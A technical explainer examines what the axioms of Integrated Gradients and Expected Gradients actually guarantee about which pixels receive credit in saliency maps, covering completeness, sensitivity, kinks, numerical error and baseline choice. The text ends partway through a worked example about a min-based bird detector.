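# Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients: what their axioms guarantee about important and unimportant pixels

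## Saliency maps and how Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients compute them

A saliency map is an image that shows how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output, usually with brighter spots for larger contributions. Integrated Gradients (IG) and Expected Gradients (EG) compute such maps for a trained neural network without changing it. Both methods give each pixel a number, called its attribution or credit, that represents its share of the output. Researchers at Google introduced IG in 2017, and a group at the University of Washington extended it to EG in 2019.

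People use these maps to check what a network relies on. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied EG to networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The maps often highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right and the edges of the image, neither of which is related to the disease. DeGrave and colleagues preferred IG and EG to other methods because, they wrote, the two are "provably guaranteed to attribute importance to important pixels" and guaranteed to attribute none to unimportant ones. Whether that is true depends on what "important" means and on how the maps are computed.

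### From class scores to saliency maps

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier takes such a list and returns a score for each class it can recognise. An attribution explains the score for one class at a time, so we write that score as a function f that turns an image x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a single number, such as the score for "dog".

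A saliency map can explain the probability of a class or the raw score that the network computes before it converts scores into probabilities. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced IG, use an output between 0 and 1, such as the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score because the probability of one class can rise just from a fall in the scores of the other classes. For example, a pixel that only lowers the "cat" score can get credit for the "dog" probability but none for the "dog" score.

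Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution problem as finding numbers a₁, …, aₙ such that aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x), relative to a second image x′, the baseline. They need the baseline because assigning blame to a cause implies a comparison with the cause's absence. For object recognition they use a black image. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish this narrow problem from explanation in general and from causal analysis, which concerns the effect of an outside intervention on a feature. Attributions answer causal questions only under extra assumptions about how the data arose.

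The oldest solution is the gradient of f with respect to each pixel i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear classifier, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the size of the weight wᵢ naturally measures how much pixel i matters. Near any given image, a deep network is approximately linear, and the gradients are the weights of that linear approximation. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines a saliency map this way.

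Each colour pixel has three attributions, one each for red, green and blue, but a saliency map shows only one value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) took the absolute value of their sum and capped it at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels would not darken all the others. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) averaged the three absolute values. If the attributions are 0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue, summing them gives 0 and the pixel is black, while averaging their absolute values gives 0.2. A pixel can therefore be black on a summed map even though some of its channels have nonzero attributions.

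The sign of a pixel's credit is also informative. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, the rims of the lesions received positive credit and their interiors negative credit. They concluded that the network was focusing on the boundary. A map of absolute values would have shown both the rims and the interiors as bright.

### Why the plain gradient fails

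The standard counterexample needs only one input and one ReLU. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the most common building block of these networks: it returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues consider

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

with baseline 0 and input 2. For x below 1 the ReLU is active and f(x) = 1 − (1 − x) = x, a line of slope 1. For x above 1 the ReLU returns zero and f(x) = 1, a flat line. Between baseline and input the output rises from 0 to 1, and since x is the only input, nothing else can be responsible for the rise. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input value, as practitioners do with the coefficients of linear models, does not help, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

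This flattening is called saturation. Beyond some point, the output stops changing with a feature, although it depended on that feature before that point. Real networks also saturate. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, as they faded a picture in from the baseline. The output for the correct class climbed early in the fade and then barely moved. The plain gradient is computed only at the finished picture, where little slope remained. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute gradient maps that highlight irrelevant parts of real photographs to the same problem, but their example, a single picture of a fireboat, doesn't show how often this happens.

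### The path formula, IG and EG

The remedy is to measure the gradient all the way from the baseline to the image. Let γ(α) be a path of images that starts at the baseline, γ(0) = x′, and ends at the image, γ(1) = x. When α grows by a small amount dα, pixel i changes by (dγᵢ/dα) dα. That change on its own moves the output by the gradient times the change. Adding up these movements over the whole path gives the pixel's credit:

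PathIGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × dγᵢ(α)/dα dα

Every choice of path defines an attribution method, and all of them together make up the family of path methods. IG takes the straight line γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), on which all pixels fade in together. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 is the picture at 30% brightness. On this line dγᵢ/dα is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which can move outside the integral:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

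The integral is the average gradient along the line, and it is the only part that depends on the network. The factor in front, the input multiplier, is the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value, which is the same for any network. If two pixels both have an average gradient of 0.01, but one has brightness 200 and the other 20, their credits are 2 and 0.2 against a black baseline. Some of the resemblance between an IG map and the photograph therefore comes from the photograph itself. A pixel that equals its baseline value has a multiplier of zero and receives no credit. This is why, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, IG with a black baseline cannot highlight the black parts of a killer whale.

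For the one-ReLU function, the multiplier is 2 − 0 = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. IG is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

EG replaces the single baseline with many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as the average of IG over baselines drawn from a distribution D. The integral inside IG is itself an average, over positions α on the line, so the two averages merge into a single expectation:

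EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

Here x′ is drawn from D, and α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If D contains only one image, EG is the same as IG. In EG, the input multiplier is inside the expectation and differs from draw to draw, so a black pixel can receive credit as long as some baselines are not black there. The IG formula in the main text of the journal version (Erion, Janizek, Sturmfels and two co-authors, 2021) lacks the multiplier, so the formula in its methods section is the one to implement.

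Suppose that in the one-ReLU example the baseline is 0 or 2 with equal chance. Baseline 0 gives a credit of 1, as before, and baseline 2 gives 0, because the multiplier is 2 − 2 = 0. EG is the average, 0.5, which is half the credit IG gives with baseline 0 for the same network and input. Both figures are correct, because IG divides up the difference between f(2) = 1 and the output at the baseline, which is 0, while EG divides up the difference between f(2) and the average output over baselines, which is 0.5.

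### How the computation works in practice

No one solves the integral exactly for a real network. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over m evenly spaced points on the line:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The one-ReLU function needs about as many points as the image networks. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, two of the five gradients are 1, so the sum gives 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of the exact value, 1. For any odd number of points m, the sum is 1 − 1/m, so the error drops below 5% at 21 points. With a single point, at the image itself, the sum is 0, and the method fails in the same way as the plain gradient.

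To check whether m is large enough, they recommend adding up the credits of all pixels and comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′), which it should equal. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the two is exactly the numerical integration error summed over all features, so errors on individual pixels can cancel. An error of +0.1 on one pixel and −0.1 on another leaves no gap. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) checks individual credits as well as their total, but for pathways through a network rather than for pixels. On 1,012 images with a black baseline, the gap in the total was typically under 1% even at the smallest numbers of steps. On the vast majority of images, the list of top-ranked pathways at 64 steps overlapped by more than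 0.9 with the list at 512 steps, so numerical error is a minor concern for ordinary image networks.

Erion and colleagues compute EG by randomly drawing a baseline from D and a position α, evaluating the expression inside the expectation, and averaging over many draws, so EG needs no evenly spaced points. By default, D is the whole training set. DeGrave and colleagues used only the COVID-negative training images so that their maps would compare each X-ray with those images.

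The average over random draws converges slowly. In the one-ReLU example, a single draw yields 2 with probability 1/4 (when the baseline is 0 and α is below one half) and 0 otherwise. This gives the correct mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.87. After 100 draws the standard error is about 0.09, or 17% of the answer, and reducing it to 5% takes about 1,200 draws. Erion and colleagues designed EG mainly for use during training, where they penalise undesirable attributions. One draw per image is enough there because the noise averages out over thousands of batches. A single saliency map doesn't benefit from that averaging. They used 100 draws for some of their published maps, so a faint speck in such a map may be sampling noise.

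### Four senses of "important"

The guarantee that DeGrave and colleagues cite speaks of important and unimportant pixels, and at least four different properties go by that name.

Function dependence is the weakest condition. A pixel has it if changing the pixel changes the output for at least one possible image. For example, if a classifier first crops ten pixels from every edge, a corner pixel lacks function dependence because changing it never changes the output.

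A pixel has a local effect in a particular image if small changes to it change the output. Suppose a network already gives a picture of a fireboat the highest score it can. Brightening one pixel of the water jet by a single grey level may not change the score, in which case the pixel has no local effect in this picture, though it might in a murkier one. The gradient is a close but imperfect measure of local effect, because it can be zero even where small changes affect the output. For example, x² has gradient zero at x = 0, although any small change to x raises it.

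A pixel has a removal effect if setting it to its baseline value, while leaving the rest of the image alone, changes the output. With a black baseline, we test the water-jet pixel in the fireboat image by painting it black and checking whether the score changes. A black pixel on the killer whale has no removal effect because painting it black changes nothing, though lightening it slightly might well change the score. DeGrave and colleagues ran a related test on whole patches. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, larger changes than almost any of 1,000 random patch swaps produced. This is good evidence that the marker as a whole mattered to the network, but it doesn't show how much any single pixel of the marker mattered.

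A pixel has label information if its value is statistically associated with the correct label, which depends only on the data and not on the network. Clark and colleagues built an example by stamping a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In one dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so its pixels helped distinguish the two animals. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so the watermark carried no information about the label.

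Using the watermark may help a network classify accurately even in the second dataset. Where the stamp covers fur, an accurate classifier has to correct for it, so its output depends on pixels without label information. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A feature can also have label information without the function depending on it. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives formal definitions close to function dependence, local effect and label information. In one of its examples, two features always equal the label, but the function depends on only one of them, even though the other also predicts the label perfectly. In another, the label is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads. Neither flip alone has any association with the label, but a function that predicts the label has to depend on both.

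A pixel with a local effect or a removal effect must have function dependence, since the image at hand is one of the possible images. Local effect and removal effect do not imply each other. At x = 2, the input to the one-ReLU function has a removal effect but no local effect, while the black pixel on the whale can have a local effect but no removal effect.

The sentence about guarantees therefore contains several claims. For each sense of "important", we need to determine whether important pixels always receive credit and whether unimportant pixels never do. The answers may also depend on the network, the baseline and the image, and for EG on the distribution of baselines.

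### Why the designers of IG turned to axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues considered two kinds of experiment for judging which maps are right, and trusted neither. The first alters the pixels with the most credit and records how far the score falls. A steep fall may mean that the right pixels got the most credit, or only that the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. The second measures how much of the credit lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also gave credit to the leaf. This could be an error in the method, or the network could really be using the leaf to recognise the butterfly. No test they could think of could separate the effects of odd data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

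They therefore set out axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have, and looked for a method that satisfies them. Sarpong and Commey explain that this approach is attractive because IG can be proved to satisfy an axiom, and the proof does not depend on a particular dataset or architecture. But an axiom excludes only the faults it describes, and none of these axioms involves the correct label, so Sundararajan and colleagues' conclusion that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method is too strong as stated.

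## Why the credits add up to the change in the output

Completeness is the axiom that the credits of all pixels add up to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. For IG it reads

IG₁(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

If a network gives a photograph a "fireboat" probability of 0.96 and the black baseline image 0.01, the credits must sum to the difference, 0.95. Each credit is then an amount of output, so adding the credits of a group of pixels gives the group's contribution. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages make sense only if the output at the baseline is close to zero, so they recommend choosing such a baseline. Two later results, Sensitivity(a) for IG and an impossibility theorem about what attributions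 reveal, also depend on completeness.

### The proof

The proof turns a function of many pixels into a function of one variable. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). As α grows, all pixels change at once, pixel i at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of the pixels' separate effects:

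g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives, for each pixel i, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the integral of the gradient for that pixel, which is IGᵢ. The two sides are equal, so the credits sum to f(x) − f(x′).

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and image (2, 3), the pixels on the straight line from baseline to image are 2α and 3α, where α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂ = 3α, which averages 1.5, so x₁ receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁ = 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ receives 3 × 1 = 3. The credits sum to 6, which equals the change in the output from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the image.

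The argument works for any path if we replace xᵢ − x′ᵢ with dγᵢ/dα, which gives the fundamental theorem for line integrals. Every path method is therefore complete, even when some pixels reverse direction along the path, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out. In the example, raising x₁ to 2 first and then x₂ to 3 gives credits of 0 and 6 instead of 3 and 3.

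But *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that completeness generally fails when some points on the path get more weight than others. In the one-ReLU example from the previous section, a weight of 2α, which favours points near the image, lowers the credit from 1 to 0.5.

For EG, we apply the result to each baseline separately and average:

EG₁(x) + … + EGₙ(x) = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

Erion and colleagues correctly state in their methods section that the credits sum to the output for the sample minus the average output over the baselines. Elsewhere they write that the credits sum to the output itself, which is true only if that average is zero. Suppose the baselines for an accurate classifier of cats and dogs are its training images, half of which show dogs. Its average "dog" probability over them is about 0.5, so the credits for a picture with a "dog" probability of 0.95 sum to about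 0.45.

### When the path runs along a kink

The chain rule requires f to be differentiable, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues allow for kinks by requiring f to be continuous and differentiable "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on a set with no volume in the space of all images (a set of measure zero). When images have two or more pixels, a line has no volume either, so f can still fail to be differentiable along the whole path.

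Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1). Every point on the path has the form (t, t). Raising x₁ from such a point increases f with slope 1, while lowering x₁ leaves f at t, a slope of 0. Because the two slopes differ, f has no partial derivative with respect to x₁ there, and the same is true for x₂. The function is smooth away from the diagonal x₁ = x₂, but the whole path lies on that diagonal. The output rises from 0 to 1, yet the partial derivatives that IG integrates don't exist anywhere along the path. Lerma and Lucas (2021) raised the same difficulty earlier in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*.

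For a fixed baseline, the images with a bad path have zero volume, so an image with random real-valued pixels would almost never have one. This reasoning doesn't carry over to photographs, because their pixels take only 256 values and ties are common. Many networks use max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. In an overexposed sky, neighbouring pixels are equal, and they stay equal along the whole line from a black baseline. The values the network computes from them can then also be tied at every α.

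Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the definition by requiring the partial derivatives to exist at almost every point of the path (for all α except a set of zero length). This condition is enough to define IG but does not guarantee completeness. The median of three pixels, with baseline (0, 0, 0) and image (1, 1, 1), is a counterexample. At any point (t, t, t) on the path, changing one pixel leaves the median at t, because the other two pixels still equal t. All three partial derivatives therefore exist and are zero, so IG gives every pixel zero credit even though the output rises by 1.

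To guarantee that the credits add up to the change in the output, we need f to be differentiable in the full sense at almost every point of the path, meaning that a single linear function approximates f in all directions at once, not just along each pixel's axis. Sarpong and Commey's condition, differentiability along the path with an integrable gradient, is adequate if we read "differentiability" in this sense. The steepness of f must also have an upper limit, which rules out jumps. If we explained a classifier's yes-or-no decision instead of its score, the gradient would be zero on both sides of the threshold, and the credits would sum to 0 even when the decision changed from 0 to 1.

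Software returns a gradient even at a kink, and it usually sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0. If a programmer writes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the computed gradient where x₁ = x₂ is (0, 1), so the credits are 0 and 1. Writing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives credits of 1 and 0 instead. Both pairs have the correct sum.

Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, prove that integrating the gradients computed by automatic differentiation software along a straight segment gives the change in output. Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, proves the chain rule behind this for continuous functions made of finitely many smooth pieces, along any path of bounded speed. Pieces that meet along the path have the same values there, so they have the same slope in the direction of the path, and the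 total is the same whichever piece the software uses.

In practice, completeness still holds when a network has kinks, but the division of credit may depend on how it is coded. This dependence violates implementation invariance, another of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms, which requires equal credits for any two networks that compute the same function. The problem arises only when a whole stretch of the path lies on kinks. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) describes an experiment in which ReLU networks with random weights landed exactly on a kink with positive probability, but isolated kinks don't affect an integral.

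### Smoothing the kinks away

Another way to deal with kinks is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called the softplus,

s(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β

A larger β makes the bend sharper, and the softplus is never more than (ln 2)/β away from the ReLU. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG on the smoothed network converges to IG on the original one as β grows, provided that almost every point on the path has a neighbourhood in which the original network equals a smooth function.

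The proof has three steps. First, the gradient of the smoothed network converges to the original gradient at almost every point of the path. Second, these gradients stay below a common bound however large β becomes, because the slope of a softplus never exceeds 1. Third, the integrals of the gradients therefore converge too, by the dominated convergence theorem. Completeness for the ReLU network follows again, because the smoothed network has no kinks and so satisfies completeness, and its outputs converge to the original ones.

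The theorem doesn't cover the diagonal path in the max example, where the limit of the smoothed credits depends on the code, just as the unsmoothed credits do. The softplus has slope 1/2 at zero for every β, so the smoothed version of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives each pixel a credit of 1/2, which looks fair. But applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ is also the maximum. When this version is smoothed, the inner softplus has slope 1/2 and value ln 2/β on the diagonal, and the outer softplus has slope 2/3 at that value. The product of the slopes is 1/3, so the credits are 1/3 and 2/3 for every β.

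### Errors in the computed sum

Completeness holds for the integral, which software approximates with a sum. For the one-ReLU example, the five-point sum is 0.8 using the gradient at the end of each interval and 1.2 using the gradient at the start. The true value, 1, lies between the two because the gradient never rises along this path. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses the difference between the two sums to bound the error for a one-layer softplus network, and shows that the sum converges faster when the softplus is smoother.

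In the one-ReLU example, that difference is 2/m for m points, so it halves when m doubles. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that the difference shrinks at about the same rate for a related method that follows causal relations between features.

The trapezoidal rule averages the two sums, and with five points it gives exactly 1. But the average can be less accurate than one of the sums alone. With 20 points, one point lands on the kink, where the software returns a gradient of 0. The end-of-interval sum is then 0.9, the start-of-interval sum is 1, and their average is 0.95.

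*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound from how fast the gradient changes at the sampled points, and places the points to minimise the bound. This approach suits smooth functions. If we explain the raw score of a pure ReLU network, the gradient is constant between kinks, so the bound for the five-point start-of-interval sum is 0, although the actual error is 0.2.

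The recommended check of the total would catch the error in the five-point sum, but it can miss far larger errors. For example, if h is the one-ReLU function, the exact credits for h(x₁) − h(x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and image (2, 2) are +1 and −1. A sum with a single point, at the image, gives 0 and 0. Both credits are wrong, but their total is correct because the output is the same at the image and the baseline.

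Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, compared approximate IG credits with exact ones on three networks that classify CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, using a black baseline. To get the exact credits, they found every place where the line from baseline to image crosses a kink. The gradient is constant between crossings, so one gradient per piece, multiplied by the length of the piece, gives IG exactly. For the approximate credits, they took enough points along the line for the total to come out approximately right.

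| Network | Average error in credits when the total looked right | Points needed for 5% error, start-of-interval sum | Points needed for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | Gradients needed for exact IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24% | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45% | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

The averages for 5% error leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points. Even so, a few hundred points were usually enough, which is practical to compute for a single map. The sum of the credits was a poor guide to when to stop adding points.

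*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* found much smaller errors. At 64 steps, the contributions of individual pathways differed from their values at 512 steps by less than a hundredth of a typical contribution. But all of its images belonged to one class, and the CIFAR10 results show that some image networks have larger errors. It is safer to double the number of points and see whether the individual credits change than to rely on the total.

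### What a correct total leaves open

Even when the credits are exact, a total of zero doesn't mean that the output doesn't depend on the pixels. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1), the gradients are +1 and −1 everywhere, so the credits are +1 and −1. They must sum to zero because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the image. The total also doesn't limit the size of the credits. For 100(x₁ − x₂), they are +100 and −100, which still sum to zero.

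Different complete methods can also divide the same total differently. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, switches the pixels from baseline to image one at a time and averages each pixel's effect over all possible orders. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 3), the output rises by 1. IG gives x₁ all of it, while the Shapley value gives each pixel 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn favour IG with an argument about fairness, which completeness does not address. In their example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and image (2, 2), the Shapley value again splits the change equally, whereas IG gives x₁ 100/101 of it, in proportion to how many times each pixel appears in the product.

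A rule can be complete even if it doesn't depend on how the network uses its pixels. One such rule gives each of the n pixels the same credit, (f(x) − f(x′))/n. These credits sum to f(x) − f(x′) by construction, without gradients, a path or numerical integration. But the classifier that first crops ten pixels from every edge removes 8,560 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, so this rule gives 17% of the total credit to pixels that cannot affect the output.

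## When a pixel that matters is certain to receive credit

Sensitivity(a) is the axiom closest to the claim that important pixels always receive credit. Sundararajan and colleagues require a feature to receive non-zero credit if it is the only one that differs between the image and the baseline, and the outputs differ. The one-ReLU function meets this condition because it has only one input. IG satisfies the axiom for this function, but the plain gradient violates it. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two other ways to make saliency maps, also violate the axiom because they pass a signal back through a ReLU only if that ReLU is active at the image itself.

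Photographs almost never meet the condition, because a colour photograph usually differs from a black image in many thousands of numbers. A picture meets it only if it is black apart from one colour channel of one pixel. For any other picture, Sensitivity(a) with a black baseline places no requirement on the attributions.

To satisfy the condition, we could copy the photograph, set one value to zero, and use the copy as the baseline. IG then gives that value a credit equal to the output for the photograph minus the output for the copy, which is exactly the removal effect. But each value needs its own baseline, and the gradients are unnecessary because we can get the same number by running the network on both pictures and subtracting.

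Summaries of the axiom sometimes omit the condition. Sarpong and Commey introduce it as the requirement that "a feature that changes the prediction must receive nonzero attribution", which IG does not satisfy.

### Why completeness is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues derive Sensitivity(a) from completeness. They argue that if only pixel i differs from the baseline and the output changes, pixel i's credit must equal the whole change. This assumes that the other pixels receive no credit, which is true of IG because it multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by that pixel's difference from the baseline. But completeness alone doesn't ensure this. A method that always gave the entire change to the top left pixel would also be complete, yet it would give any other pixel no credit, even if only that pixel had changed.

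The original paper extends the argument to all path methods, but Lundstrom and colleagues note that it works only for monotone paths. On a monotone path, a pixel that starts and ends at the same value cannot change in between, so it receives no credit. If the path can reverse direction, the pixel's value can change and then return, and the pixel may receive credit.

A path method can be complete and still violate Sensitivity(a). For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 0). Only x₁ differs, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the path first raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, and finally lowers x₂ back to 0. While x₁ rises, x₂ is 1 and the output stays at 0, so x₁ gets no credit. The output rises only as x₂ falls, so x₂ gets the full credit of 1 even though it has the same value in the image and the baseline. The straight-line path gives x₁ the full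 credit instead.

### The version for Expected Gradients

Erion and colleagues list "sensitivity" among the axioms that EG satisfies, but they define it as the dummy axiom, which concerns pixels that do not matter. Lundstrom and colleagues supply the counterpart of Sensitivity(a) for EG. If every baseline in the distribution matches the image in all pixels except pixel i, and the average output over the baselines differs from the output at the image, then EG gives pixel i non-zero credit.

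We can prove this one baseline at a time. Each baseline x′ differs from x only at pixel i, so IG gives that pixel f(x) − f(x′). Expected Gradients averages this over the baselines, which gives pixel i a credit of f(x) − E[f(x′)]. This is nonzero by assumption.

When the baselines are the training images, the condition is even harder to meet than with a single black baseline. Every training image would have to match the explained picture in all but one pixel, which doesn't happen in ordinary collections of photographs.

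### A guarantee for ordinary photographs

A guarantee for photographs has to allow many pixels to change at once, so it needs an assumption about the gradient instead. Suppose that the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is at least m at every point on the line from baseline to image, where m is a positive number. Then its average on the line is also at least m. IG multiplies this average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so

|IGᵢ(x)| ≥ m × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

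The credit is positive if the pixel is brighter than its baseline value and negative if it is darker. If the derivative is at most −m along the whole line, the same bound holds with the signs reversed. For example, if the "dog" score rises by at least 0.01 per grey level of a pixel with brightness 200 everywhere on the line, that pixel's credit against a black baseline is at least 2, no matter how many other pixels change along the line.

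A network that saturates has flat stretches where the derivative is 0, so no positive m is a lower bound for the derivative on the whole line. But if the derivative is never negative on the line and is at least some positive m on a fraction q of it, the absolute value of the credit is still at least q × m × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. For the one-ReLU function at x = 2, the derivative is 1 on half of the line and 0 on the rest, so the bound is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1, which equals the credit that IG gives.

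Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a related axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls along any monotone path from baseline to image, no pixel may receive negative credit. IG satisfies this axiom, but the axiom permits zero credit, so it cannot replace the lower bound.

Software for IG already computes the derivatives at the sampled points. Recording each pixel's smallest and largest derivative would therefore take almost no extra computation, and it would show which pixels appear to meet the assumption, although the derivative could still change sign between sampled points. Ordinary training does not force the derivative to keep one sign, so many pixels in a real photograph may fail this check.

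EG needs a further assumption: the pixel must lie on one side of all the baselines. If xᵢ is at least as large as x′ᵢ for every baseline, and the derivative is at least m on every line, averaging the bound gives

EGᵢ(x) ≥ m × (xᵢ − E[x′ᵢ])

If some baselines are darker than the pixel and others are brighter, their contributions have opposite signs and can cancel. In a large set of photographs, the brightness at any one position ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 255. Only pixels that are almost pure black or pure white are sure to be darker than every baseline or brighter than every baseline, so the guarantee for EG does not cover most pixels in a typical picture.

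If the derivative also has an upper limit, some of these pixels are again certain to receive credit. Suppose the derivative always lies between m and M, the pixel has brightness 200, and the baseline value is 100 or 220 with equal chance. The darker baseline contributes at least 0.5 × 100 × m, and the brighter one subtracts at most 0.5 × 20 × M. The credit is therefore at least 50m − 10M, which is positive if M is less than five times m.

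### Black pixels and average pixels

If a pixel equals its baseline value, the lower bound and the pixel's credit are both zero, as with the black parts of the killer whale. Lundstrom and colleagues give the similar example of a blackbird explained with a black baseline.

Suppose the "blackbird" score is f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − x₁, where x₁ is a pixel on the bird, x₂ is a pixel in the bright sky, and the image is (0, 1). Brightening the bird pixel lowers the score, so the pixel has a local effect and function dependence, but IG with an all-black baseline gives it zero credit. IG can also miss label information, since blackness helps to tell this bird from other species. Under the removal effect, zero is correct, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. With an all-white baseline, the same pixel would receive (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1.

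None of this violates Sensitivity(a), which applies only to a pixel that differs from its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey consider it misleading to give no credit to pixels that match the baseline, because black pixels are features of the picture too. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) raises the same problem for medical images, where an unsuitable baseline can suppress credit in the regions of interest because the pixels there match it.

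EG can give credit to black pixels, but in a linear model the blind spot moves to the average. The derivative for pixel i is the weight wᵢ everywhere, so the formula for EG reduces to

EGᵢ(x) = wᵢ × (xᵢ − E[x′ᵢ])

In a linear model, Expected Gradients gives zero credit to any pixel at its average baseline value, however large its weight. Suppose the weight is 0.01, the baseline value is 20 or 220 with equal chance, and the pixel has brightness 120. The two baselines give credits of +1 and −1, which average to 0. The pixel still has function dependence and a local effect. It also has a removal effect for each baseline, since setting it to 20 lowers the output by 1 and setting it to 220 raises the output by 1, although these two effects average to zero.

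In a nonlinear model, a pixel at its average value can still get credit. For example, if the one-ReLU function is evaluated at x = 1 with baselines 0 and 2, x equals the average baseline. IG gives x a credit of 1 with the first baseline and 0 with the second, so EG gives it the average, 0.5.

IG has the same blind spot if its single baseline is the average input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used that baseline for the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose chaotic solutions circle two lobes. All three variables received little credit near the centre, between the lobes, where the state is close to the baseline. A reader could easily mistake closeness to the average for irrelevance.

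### A pixel the output needs but another pixel limits

Suppose a network detects a bird only when it detects both an eye and a beak. Its score is min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the evidence for the eye and x₂ is the evidence for the beak. A single ReLU is enough to compute this score, as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with baseline (0, 0).

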